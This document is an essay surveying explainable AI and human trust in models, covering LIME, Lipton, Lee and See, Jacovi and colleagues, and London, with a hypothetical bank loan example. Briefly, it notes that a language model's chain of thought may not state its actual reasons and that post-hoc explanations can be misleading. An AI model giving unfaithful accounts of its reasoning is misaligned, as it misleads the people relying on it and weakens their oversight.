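# Trust in AI Systems and the Demand for Explainable AI

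## What explainable AI is and why it was asked for

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field that aims to give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. It grew up around machine learning, in which developers build a system by fitting it to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Some researchers design models simple enough for a person to read, while others develop ways to explain models that nobody can read. The benefit they most often promise is trust, because people who see the reasons for an output should be better able to decide whether to accept it. Researchers disagree about whether explanations deliver this benefit, partly because they use the words "explanation" and "trust" loosely.

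A hypothetical case helps distinguish the terms. A loan officer at a bank receives an application for 20,000. The bank's model estimates a 0.58 probability that the applicant will repay, and the bank normally lends at 0.65 or above. The officer cannot inspect the model. She may overrule it, but she is then accountable for the loan. To decide, she has the model's estimate, the application form and her own experience with borrowers.

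### Why learned models are opaque

Older AI systems would have given the loan officer more information about a decision. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) describes how early systems mostly worked by logical inference and could print a trace of their steps. A loan program might have applied the rule "refuse anyone with two late payments in the past year", which the officer could have read and challenged. But such programs failed too easily on real-world problems, and even their traces often didn't satisfy users. The models that replaced them form their own internal representations from data. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's predictions for past loans come close to what those borrowers did, and nobody writes down a reason. The result may be a thousand decision trees whose votes the software averages, or a neural network with millions of weights,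 which wouldn't explain a refusal to the officer even if the bank printed them all.

Opacity in this sense differs from secrecy, and it comes in degrees. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three things people mean when they call a model transparent. The strictest is that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A looser one is that each part of the model has a meaning someone can state; for example, one weight stands for late payments and another for the age of the accounts. The third is that the training procedure is understood well enough to prove it will settle on a single solution, which mathematicians can do for some simple models but not for deep neural networks.

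Credit scoring still uses readable models. FICO, the American credit-score company, trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a borrower, and cites interpretability as one reason. Lipton warns that such models are not inherently readable. No one can understand a weighted sum of several thousand facts, and even a single weight can mislead. In his example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A weight on "has a second mortgage" could likewise change sign when the bank adds income to the model.

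Gunning and Aha describe a tension between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. Their graph of this tension shows what researchers expected, not measured results. That expectation explains why so much work went into explaining opaque models after the fact instead of replacing them.

### What an explanation looks like

Such after-the-fact explanations are called post-hoc, and the loan officer might see several kinds. The most common is feature importance, which shows how much each part of the input affected the output. She would see a list next to the 0.58: high debt ratio, minus 0.14; two late payments, minus 0.09; nine years with the same employer, plus 0.06.

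The best-known method for producing such a list is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tried out on text and images. Moved to the loan, it would go as follows. The program breaks the application into parts that a person can recognise, such as the debt ratio or the late payments. It makes several thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of those parts switched off (on a loan form, replaced by the average applicant's value), and runs every copy through the bank's model to see what score comes back. Copies close to the real application get more weight than distant ones. Finally the program fits a short weighted sum to all these scores, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, with *f* for the bank's model and *g* for the short sum, LIME looks for the *g* that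 minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is the same copy written as a list of which parts are present or absent, and πₓ(z) measures how close the copy is to the real application *x*. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of parts the explanation may mention.

LIME doesn't use the internal workings of *f*, so it works on any model. But *g* imitates *f* only for cases close to this applicant's, and if the model's behaviour is far from linear even there, no short sum will describe it well. In a test on simple models that used at most ten features for any case, LIME's lists included more than 90% of the features the models used. This is good evidence that LIME's explanations of simple models are faithful, meaning that they describe what the model did, but it is harder to tell how faithful explanations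 of complex models are.

With an explanation by example, the officer would instead see the five past applicants whom the model represents as most similar to this one, and learn that three of them defaulted. Lipton compares this to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the result, such as "with 5,000 more income the loan would be granted". It is short, and the applicant can act on it. But it describes how the model scores applicants, which is not the same as their creditworthiness. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio just by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. An applicant who did this in response to a counterfactual about debt ratio would raise their score but be no more likely to repay.

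The software might also print a rationale in ordinary prose, often written by a second model. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and another, trained on human players' explanations, produced the commentary. That commentary could sound right and still misdescribe the first model's choices. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, bring a newer variant. If the bank used one to assess the application, the model could write out its reasoning step by step before giving the verdict. This text, known as a chain of thought, reads like a record of the decision, but as Atf and Lewis (2025) point out in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, it may not give the actual reasons for the answer.

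All of these explain one output. To decide whether to use the model at all, the bank's managers need to know how it behaves across thousands of applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore separate trusting a prediction from trusting a model. To help people judge a model, they use a program to select a few cases whose explanations together cover the most important features. Their example is a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out test data. LIME's explanations pointed to words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data did worse on the original test, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%. Crowd workers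 with no background in machine learning, shown explanations from the two classifiers side by side, mostly picked the better one. A manager going by test accuracy alone would have picked the worse one, though a more realistic test, such as the one on web pages, would also have exposed the fault.

### Trust and reliance

People worried about when to defer to machines before machine learning existed. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on systems ranging from autopilots to factory controls, and opened with examples of people trusting automation too much or too little. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.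 Lee and See use Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) terms for these failures, calling overreliance on automation misuse and the rejection of useful automation disuse.

They also distinguish trust from reliance, which later work often blurs. Trust is an attitude in which the officer believes that the model will do what she expects and accepts the risk that it will not, while reliance is the act of following its score. The two usually occur together, but she may trust the model and have no time to consult it, or distrust it and follow it anyway because her manager insists. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, call this second case reliance without trust. They add that trust is always trust in someone or something for a particular purpose. A person may trust a dentist with a root canal but not with heart surgery, and the officer may trust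 the model on salaried applicants but not on the self-employed.

For single outputs, the two failures are called overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, as when the officer refuses the applicant because of the 0.58 although she would have repaid. Underreliance is rejecting an output that is right. Lee and See want designers to aim for calibration, a match between the user's trust and what the system can do. By that standard, more trust is not in itself an improvement, and an explanation of a bad model should reduce trust.

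This picture is somewhat at odds with the later hopes for explanation. For Lee and See, trust guides people when fully understanding the machine is impractical. Explainable AI was meant to supply some of that missing understanding and to ground trust in it.

### How the demand took shape

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the claim in an experiment that became the standard illustration of the field. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. It was meant to tell wolves from huskies, but in the 20 training photographs every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. The subjects were 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Ten of the students said they trusted the classifier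 to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The students then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed only the patches that had counted towards the prediction. This time, 3 said they trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

This change brought trust closer to what the classifier deserved, and the effect is large. But the experiment was small, and its design favoured the method. The subjects knew what a spurious correlation was, the flaw was easy to see in a picture, and answering the same questions twice may itself have prompted second thoughts. The experiment also had no good classifier for comparison, so it cannot show whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones or just make them warier. In another example from the same paper, an image network labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, and LIME highlighted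 the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that such an explanation increases trust even though the answer is wrong, because the mistake is a reasonable one. That added trust may be warranted for the network as a whole, but it can lead someone who has to act on that one label to rely on it too much.

Lipton complained the same year that papers claimed their models were interpretable without saying what the word meant, and did not define trust clearly either. If trusting a model means confidence that it predicts well, he argued, then accuracy figures are enough and "interpretability would serve no purpose". He concluded that people ask for interpretations when the score a model is trained to maximise leaves out something they care about. For example, one hospital model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the data only because those patients had received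 more aggressive treatment, which they would have lost if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first. Lipton asked that anyone claiming to offer a post-hoc explanation state its purpose and show that the explanation serves it. He also warned that developers who tune explanations to please people may produce ones that are plausible but misleading.

The largest early response came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, including people who ran and evaluated the programme, says it was conceived in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, set the goal that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" carries over Lee and See's point. Eleven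 teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha describe two typical users: an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's many alerts are false alarms, and an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle and needs to know when it will fail. They also held that no automatic measure would be sufficient, so the teams had to run experiments in which people did a task with full, partial and no explanations, and measure both their performance and their satisfaction.

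Academic interest rose steeply over the same years. Benk and colleagues found 157 Google Scholar results for "trust in AI" from all years up to 2017, and 7,310 from 2021 to 2023.

### Who asks for explanations

DARPA had the end user in mind, the person who acts on the output. In the bank that is the loan officer, who wants to know whether the model's score of 0.58 is wrong. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, what she could change, and how to object if the bank has its facts wrong. Lipton argues that for her to object, the explanation must make claims that someone could show to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. Some legal rules on automated decisions take a similar approach. The explanation "With 5,000 more income" is fairly useful to the applicant but gives the officer almost no help in judging whether the score is right.

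Developers use explanations to find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number turned out to predict the diagnosis. Such a leak is very hard to spot in raw data but obvious once "patient ID" tops a list of important features. Explanations can also help fix faults. Crowd workers struck out irrelevant words from the explanations of the faulty newsgroup classifier, and after three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, the classifier did much better on the web pages.

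An auditor or regulator cares less about any single loan than about the pattern across all of them, such as whether the model marks down applicants of one race. Lipton observes that overall accuracy offers little assurance about this. Explanations of individual decisions may not settle the question either, because a model whose explanations list "postcode" and never "race" could still be using postcode as a stand-in for race.

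## The view that explanations can give users good grounds for trust

Whether explanations produce trust depends on what trust in a machine is, and much of the field did not address that question. The LIME paper is the most cited of the 1,156 empirical articles on trust in AI that Benk and colleagues reviewed, yet it does not define trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines it and uses the definition to work out what explanations could contribute. It concludes that an explanation gives a user good grounds for trust if it shows her how the model really reasons and she can recognise that reasoning as sound.

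### Vulnerability and anticipation

The definition starts from trust between people. One person trusts another if she believes he will act in her best interest and accepts being vulnerable to his actions. Such trust makes other people predictable enough to work with. Jacovi and colleagues apply the ideas of vulnerability and prediction to trust in machines.

A user is vulnerable if relying on the model could lead to something she doesn't want, and she sees both that it might happen and that it would be bad for her. In credit scoring, one of their examples, the loan officer risks a default by an applicant she accepts on the model's advice. The applicant, if she has any say in whether the bank uses the model, risks being refused a loan she deserves or charged a higher interest rate on it. This definition implies, a little oddly, that someone who thinks the model cannot err does not trust it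 at all, because she perceives no risk. Blind faith of that kind is a large part of what people fear when they worry about trust in machines.

By trusting a model, the user hopes to anticipate that it will behave as intended. Jacovi and colleagues treat this anticipation as the goal of trust, not as a sign of it. The officer may trust a model whose behaviour she cannot predict at all, but then her trust does not achieve its goal.

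### The contract

Trust is always for a particular purpose, so the definition must also specify what the user trusts the model to do. Jacovi and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that the obvious answer, "to be correct", is less simple than it looks. They imagine a model that chooses between two labels and is right only half the time. Although it seems that nobody could trust such a model to be correct, its errors may follow a pattern that an explanation may reveal.

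Some invented figures show what this is worth. The bank's model labels 1,000 applicants "will repay" or "will default". Half are salaried and half are self-employed. It is right about 450 of the 500 salaried applicants (90%) and 50 of the 500 self-employed (10%), which makes 500 out of 1,000. An officer who follows every label is therefore right half the time. An officer who knows about the split accepts the label for salaried applicants, reverses it for the self-employed, and is right 450 + 450 = 900 times. The model itself has not changed. In general, if the model is right with frequency *p* in one half of the cases and *q* in the other, a user who knows both figures can reach an accuracy of

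½ · [max(p, 1 − p) + max(q, 1 − q)]

This comes to 0.9 when *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1. It stays at 0.5 when both are 0.5, because there is no pattern to reveal. Reversing the label also requires a task with only two possible answers. A doctor who knows that a model has picked a wrong diagnosis from twenty options still has to choose among the other nineteen.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means trusting that one can tell the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, rather than trusting its overall accuracy. The example makes a good case for giving users this information, but a weaker one for giving it through explanations. A table of the model's accuracy by type of applicant would show the same split, and Jacovi and colleagues note that well-calibrated probabilities can have a similar effect. A feature-importance list would help only indirectly. It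 might show the officer that the model counts irregular income in an applicant's favour, but she would have to know from experience that this is backwards.

Jacovi and colleagues use the term "contract" for a particular behaviour that a user trusts a system to maintain. Correctness is one contract, and others concern privacy, fairness or resistance to attack. A contract may have nothing to do with the task the developers trained the model for. For example, a classifier of medical samples that is useless for diagnosis could still reveal correlations worth investigating. A contract also includes its context, since the same classifier may do well on samples like its training data and badly on samples with rare features. Jacovi and colleagues use the European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI as a list of contracts worth having, and they list the kinds of documentation and explanation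 relevant to each. For several items, including protocols for access to data and redress for people the system has harmed, they name no explanation method.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, thinks that the field overrates explanations, but he keeps the contract and makes it computable. His contracts have three parts: the data on which the model must perform, the tasks that measure its behaviour, and a rule *S* that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. How trustworthy the model is on that contract is then the user's probability that it will succeed, given her evidence *B*:

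P( S(f, T, D) = 1 | B )

Here *f* is the model, *T* the tasks and *D* the data distribution. For the loan officer, *D* might be next year's applicants, *T* the share of them that the model labels correctly, and *S* a requirement that this share be at least 85%. Shen admits that some demands, such as ethical conduct, are hard to put in this form. He would rather people try to quantify them than rely on interpretability.

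### Trust as a belief in a commitment

The idea of a contract comes from philosophy. Many philosophers separate trust from mere reliance, such as relying on a shelf to hold books. ("Reliance" here does not mean following an AI output.) Some place the difference in the goodwill of the person trusted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that Katherine Hawley rejected this and argued that the difference is a commitment. Nobody blames a shelf for falling, because it has no commitments. For Hawley, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it, while to distrust her is to believe in the commitment but not rely on her. Without a commitment, neither attitude makes sense. Hawley's example is two armed strangers who meet in the desert in the Wild West, where no truce applies. Each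 may predict whether the other will shoot, but neither can trust or distrust the other not to.

In *Commitment in Cases of Trust and Distrust*, Tallant (2017) gives counterexamples to Hawley's account and revises it. In one case, Ethel is going on holiday and two reliable friends offer to water her plants. She chooses Alistair over Alice because he has been having problems and needs a reason to get out of the house. Alice made a promise and Ethel doesn't rely on it, so by Hawley's definition Ethel distrusts Alice, which is plainly false. Tallant therefore adds that we distrust someone only if doubts about her are our reason for not relying on her. On his version, trusting someone requires only believing that we could rely on her if necessary.

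His repair is useful in AI research. An officer who has no doubts about the model may still ignore its score because the application form already settles the matter. Experimenters therefore cannot tell whether people distrust an AI just by counting how often they reject its outputs.

The commitment is harder to identify when the trusted party is a machine. Jacovi and colleagues answer that people do attribute intentions to AI systems, and they restrict their definition to systems that people treat this way. They also say that "contract" implies an obligation on the developer. Shen rejects the first part of this answer, arguing that an AI model is a function that returns the same output whenever it gets the same input and random seed, and that treating it as a moral agent can mislead the public. The dispute has a limited effect on the theory, because a model can keep or break a contract without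 intending anything, and a user can be right or wrong about which it will do.

### Distrust

Distrust is also a belief about a contract. The officer distrusts the model if she believes that it cannot maintain the contract and she therefore does not accept the vulnerability. An officer who has just heard of the model and has no opinion about it neither trusts nor distrusts it.

Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, would separate trust and distrust further, drawing on psychologists who treat them as separate dimensions. A person can then be high on both, using a system for what it does well and watching closely for its failures. This describes a good user of AI rather well, although Visser and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done little to test the two-dimensional view. Contracts explain some of this behaviour more simply.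 An officer who trusts the model on salaried applicants and distrusts it on the self-employed holds two ordinary beliefs about two different contracts.

### When trust is warranted

A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can maintain that contract. Trustworthiness is a property of the model and trust is an attitude of the user, and either can exist without the other. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, which means that the user's trust would change if someone changed the model's capability.

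Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both polished interfaces and good models, so a polished interface is evidence of a good model but doesn't make the model good. If the officer trusts the model because of its interface, she will go on trusting it after the bank puts a worse model behind the same interface. Her trust is unwarranted even while the model is good, though the model then performs as she expects. Jacovi and colleagues also cite a study in which a clinical display raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

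Sociologists more often judge trust by its outcome, and consider it justified if the trusted person did not betray it. Jacovi and colleagues depart from this because chance plays such a large part in human affairs. A person who is able and willing to keep a promise may fail because she catches a cold, and it is then hard to say whether she was trustworthy. They think a machine is a simpler case because it has no real intentions and its capabilities are well defined. The claim about capabilities is optimistic for models whose behaviour on new data is unknown.

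Jacovi and colleagues treat warranted trust as the same thing as calibrated trust, the match between trust and capability that Lee and See wanted, but trust can meet the causal definition without being calibrated. Suppose the officer accepts 98% of the outputs of a model that is right 80% of the time. The bank replaces it with one that is right 60% of the time, and she now accepts 78%. Her acceptance fell by as much as the model's accuracy, so her trust is warranted in the causal sense, but it is 18 points too high both times. An officer who trusts the model because of its interface might also happen to accept 80% of the outputs of the 80% model, and be calibrated by luck. Shen uses "unwarranted trust" for any mismatch in level and cites Jacovi and colleagues for the term, so readers have to check which meaning a writer intends. Users need trust that has both the right cause and the right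 level. Even then, a matching rate doesn't guarantee that an officer accepts the right outputs, because the 80 out of 100 she accepts could include all 20 wrong ones.

The wording of the formal definition is also too broad. It counts trust as warranted if it is "theoretically possible" to manipulate the model's capability so that the trust changes, and almost any trust passes this test. Even the officer who likes the screens would lose faith if the model approved every applicant and half of them defaulted. Taken literally, the definition makes her trust warranted, though the interface example was supposed to show that it isn't. The definition works better if warrant is a matter of degree that depends on how much trust changes across the range of faults a model is likely to have.

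### Trust from the model's reasoning

Trustworthiness can cause trust in two ways. A patient may trust her doctor because the doctor supports her advice with respectable studies, or because the doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues call the first kind of trust intrinsic, because it comes from the reasoning, and the second extrinsic, because it comes from observed behaviour, such as test results or a record in use. They regard explanation as "uniquely positioned" to give ordinary users intrinsic trust. Shen replies that being able to run a model on any data one likes is enough to evaluate it, even without seeing its reasoning.

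Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand the model's true reasoning and that this reasoning match what she already considers good reasoning. The loan officer has seen borrowers fail because of heavy debts and late payments. If an accurate explanation shows that the model relies on these, she gains intrinsic trust. If it shows that the model counts the commas in the application, an example from Jacovi and colleagues, she has good reason to distrust it. She doesn't have to understand everything, just as the patient doesn't have to follow the studies her doctor cites, so long as she knows that they are respectable and support the advice. It may be enough for the officer to learn that certain irrelevant features play no part.

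Someone who has no expectations about good reasoning in the field cannot gain intrinsic trust, however simple the model. A layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree for diagnosing a rare disease without knowing whether a competent doctor would branch there. Visser and colleagues cite some evidence for this in their survey, a study in which domain experts used explanations to adjust their view of a model, while novices relied on it too much because they couldn't detect its errors. They also found that most of the papers they surveyed, 31 in all, did not target a particular type of user and often recruited participants through crowdsourcing platforms. If those participants had no expectations about the task, explanations would, on this theory, give them no intrinsic trust, and the results may not carry over to experts.

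Expectations can also be mistaken. An officer who wrongly believes that tenants are bad risks will be reassured by a model that marks tenants down, and she will be suspicious of a model that has found a real pattern she doesn't know about. Jacovi and colleagues partly guard against this by counting an expectation as relevant only if it helps to uphold the contract. But the officer cannot tell from her expectations alone which of them do. She would have to compare them with what happened to past borrowers. Intrinsic trust is therefore only as good as the expertise behind it, which must itself be checked against outcomes.

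The requirement that the user understand the *true* reasoning is just as hard to meet, because an explanation can be clear and agreeable but unfaithful to the model. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* responds by extending contracts to explanation methods. Developers should specify the uses for which people can and cannot trust an explanation. For LIME, such a contract might cover only cases where its short weighted sum fits the model closely around the application in question.

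### A restated aim for explainable AI

Jacovi and colleagues propose that an explanation may do any of three things: make the AI more trustworthy, increase trust in a trustworthy AI, or increase distrust in an untrustworthy one. This replaces the usual promise that explanations will increase trust. Each case requires a stated contract, and the resulting trust or distrust must be warranted. As the coin-flip example suggests, explanation makes an AI more trustworthy because a user who can locate a model's errors can do things with it that she couldn't do before.

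By this standard, the wolf and husky experiment succeeded, because explanations lowered the students' trust in a bad classifier. Jacovi and colleagues think that few systems will ever be trustworthy on every contract that matters, and that warranted distrust makes the rest usable. The officer can use the model for salaried applicants because she knows not to use it for others. Visser and colleagues find that work on explanation has focused on getting people to use good systems and neglected the danger that they will trust bad ones.

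Jacovi and colleagues ask developers to state which contracts their models maintain, because users will otherwise assume contracts that nobody intended. A vendor who has tested a credit model only on salaried applicants should say so, instead of leaving a bank to infer from a single accuracy figure that the model works for all applicants.

Jacovi and colleagues ask experimenters to make sure that participants face some risk. If people have nothing to lose, or already know the answer, asking them whether they trust a model measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. To show how often research falls short, Jacovi and colleagues looked at ERASER, a collection of seven datasets for studying explanations of language-processing models. They sorted the datasets by the length of the texts, as a rough measure of how much a person would want help, and by whether a mistake would harm anyone. Only two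 or three of the seven combined long texts with a risk of harm. In one of these, the task was to read reports of clinical trials, about 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and judge whether the treatment had worked. They acknowledge that the cut-offs are rough, and an easy task can also call for trust if the stakes are high.

Risk is hard to produce in a laboratory. According to Visser and colleagues, many studies use a mock task with a simulated model. This lets the experimenter control exactly how good the model is, which is useful for research on trust, but it provides no evidence about any real explanation method. Participants are also in a very different position from the loan officer, who is responsible for the loan.

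### Measuring warranted trust

Asking people whether they trust a model cannot reveal whether their trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, changing the model's real trustworthiness (by handicapping it, improving it, or replacing it with an oracle), and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

Suppose a group of loan officers accept 88% of the outputs of a model that is right 90% of the time. An experimenter then cuts the model's accuracy by 30 points, to 60%, without changing the interface. Acceptance falls by only 4 points, to 84%, so the officers' decisions to accept outputs depended mostly on something other than the model's accuracy. Out of every 100 outputs, 40 are now wrong and the officers reject only 16, so they accept at least 24 wrong ones.

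Such a result needs careful reading because acceptance measures reliance, which can occur without trust. The officers may also have had no chance to notice the change, if they never learn which borrowers default and the explanations look much as before. The result would still show that their trust was unwarranted, but the fault would lie in their information rather than their judgement. Repeating the task may itself change people's answers, as in the wolf and husky experiment, so it would be safer to randomly assign each officer to either the good model or the handicapped one. To find out what the explanations contribute, the experimenter would need to test both models with and without them. If acceptance fell by 4 points without explanations and by 20 with them, the explanations would be making trust respond to the quality of the model. Several of the studies in Visser and colleagues' survey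 vary a model's accuracy to see whether users notice and adjust. When Jacovi and colleagues wrote, they considered methods for testing whether trust is warranted to be underdeveloped.

A related measure is simulatability, the user's ability to predict what the model will output in a given case. The officer reads an application, guesses the model's verdict, and checks whether she was right. This tests whether she can anticipate the model's behaviour, which is the goal of trust, but it assumes she already trusts the model. It also can't test contracts that nobody can observe in a single case, such as privacy or equal treatment across thousands of applicants. Jacovi and colleagues warn against relying on simulatability alone, because a user's predictions may depend on something other than the model's trustworthiness, such as the interface, that will be missing in other situations. An officer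 might also predict all the model's verdicts on self-employed applicants without realising that most of them are wrong.

### Good and bad reasons in medicine

*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* turns the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic trust into one between two kinds of trustworthiness. A medical system is internally trustworthy if people can follow its reasoning and that reasoning agrees with human reasoning. It is externally trustworthy if rigorous evaluation and proper regulation support confidence in how it behaves. The article also sets a stricter condition for trust than Jacovi and colleagues do, since the user's trust must rest on her assessment of the system and not just be caused in some way by the system's trustworthiness.

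The article distinguishes eight cases, according to whether a person trusts or distrusts a system, whether the system is trustworthy, and whether the person's reasons are good. It accepts only trusting a trustworthy system and distrusting an untrustworthy one, in both cases for good reasons. The table gives the article's examples.

| The patient | For a reason that bears on the system | For a reason that does not |
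|---|---|---|
| trusts a trustworthy system | It has a good record, proper validation and the agreement of experts | It is convenient to use |
| trusts an untrustworthy system | One of its recommendations agrees with medical guidelines | The developer advertises aggressively |
| distrusts a trustworthy system | It gives one dangerous, untypical recommendation | The patient is prejudiced against the company's head |
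| distrusts an untrustworthy system | Its training data left out people of the patient's ethnic group | The patient believes that the company's head belongs to a secret cabal |

The patient who trusts a good system because it is convenient is not harmed this time, but she will probably trust the next convenient system for the same reason, and that one may be bad. This is a better argument for caring about the causes of trust than the comparison with sociology that Jacovi and colleagues give.

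A patient who trusts a bad system after one sensible recommendation poses a problem for intrinsic trust. She has compared the reasoning behind that recommendation with medical guidelines and found that they agree. The article's example is Watson for Oncology, which suggested overly aggressive treatments for cancer patients, but a single recommendation from such a system could still be sound. An explanation of one output gives her grounds for trusting that output, and she may be tempted to trust the whole system. She could avoid this mistake by checking every recommendation against the guidelines, but the article notes that she would then no longer be trusting the system in the article's sense, which involves handing over some discretion.

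### The developer behind the model

People often trust a product because they trust the company that makes it. Jacovi and colleagues leave this kind of trust out of their model. They accept that a developer's incentives matter, and suggest, for example, that people who face discrimination may have more reason to trust tools from teams that represent them. But they classify such trust as indirect trust between people, and say their definition of warranted trust does not apply to it. This is hard to reconcile with their use of contracts, because if a contract implies an obligation and the developer has that obligation, their theory leaves out the only party that could owe the user anything.

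Shen mostly sets the same problem aside but describes its structure. When one person deals with an AI system that another has deployed, each has to judge both the system and the other person. They may have seen different evidence about the system, or they may agree about what it can do but disagree about what it is for. Shen compares this to nuclear weapons, where one state can fear how another will use its missiles because it is confident that they work.

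Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a company. Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups* that Hawley doubted it, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and mere reliance does not apply to groups. Bennett accepts that her arguments put the burden of proof on those who want to speak of trusting groups, and he tries to meet it with an account that, like hers, is based on commitments. If he is right, a bank could, in the full sense, owe its applicants an accurate explanation, and they could trust or distrust it to give one.

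Whether an explanation gives good grounds for trust also depends on the provider's incentives. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) calls the link between explanation and trust controversial, and argues that an explanation can raise trust only if the person who receives it can test it or have an expert do so. The provider must also expect to deal with that person again, because otherwise it loses nothing by giving a false explanation. The loan officer's situation nearly meets these conditions. She sees the model's explanations every day, can compare them with what borrowers later do, and can complain to a vendor that wants to keep the bank's business. The applicant gets one explanation, which she cannot test, from a bank that has just refused her and may never deal with her again.

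## The view that testing and accountable institutions give better grounds

An applicant who cannot check the bank's explanation may still have good reason to accept its decision if someone competent has tested the model and someone accountable will correct mistakes. Several philosophers and medical researchers think that testing and accountability are generally a better basis for trust than explanations. Such trust is a form of what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust, which comes from a system's observed behaviour. Most defenders of this view argue from medicine, where people have long used treatments that nobody can fully explain.

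### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made this case in 2019 by comparing opaque models with ordinary drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. By 2019 they had also used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and how it worked was still uncertain. They justified prescribing both drugs with evidence that patients got better.

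London adds that plausible explanations of why a treatment should work have harmed patients. In medicine, such explanations are weak evidence that the treatment does work. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene to prevent it, and the investigators stopped the trial early because more of them developed cancer and died than in the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the last stage of testing before approval, fail there.

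Doctors cannot always explain their own judgements either. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses draws on associations that she may be unable to state, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. The reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that led to her decision. It is at least easy to measure how often a model is right. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its staff can understand it, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that the more accurate model would have avoided. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless evidence shows a benefit that makes up for these errors.

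London also addresses the case of the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. He argues that the model correctly predicted who would die under current care, which was what its data could show. It would have misled only a hospital that used it to predict who would die without that care. London therefore wants regulators to limit each model to named tasks, much as they approve a drug for named conditions. Developers would test the model on several datasets and look for circumstances in which its accuracy drops. They would then compare it with existing care in trials that measure patients' health, and the hospital would keep auditing it in use.

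The comparison with drugs has a weakness: lithium's effects are unexplained because nobody knows enough about the brain, whereas an opaque model's outputs are unexplained because nobody knows enough about the model. Rudin draws this distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where "explanation" means an understanding of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. London is right that understanding the model doesn't supply an understanding of the world. Learning that a model associates asthma with survival doesn't tell a doctor what keeps those patients alive, but it does tell her something useful about where the model will go wrong.

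Rudin thinks developers should use interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high, and that these models can sometimes be as accurate as opaque ones. When they are, London's objection does not apply, because he opposes only giving up accuracy. The remaining disagreement is about how often interpretable models are less accurate. Developers can check this for a given task by building both kinds of model.

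### Reliability without insight

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, supply a theory of knowledge to go with this view. They call it computational reliabilism. According to it, a person has good reason to believe a result if a reliable process produced it, whether or not she understands the process. Their example is an imaginary system, dose-AI, which calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff may believe that a dose is right because dose-AI gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal version, which Durán and Formanek first proposed for computer simulations, compares a reliable system with a lucky one:

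P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable system whose first results were right by luck)

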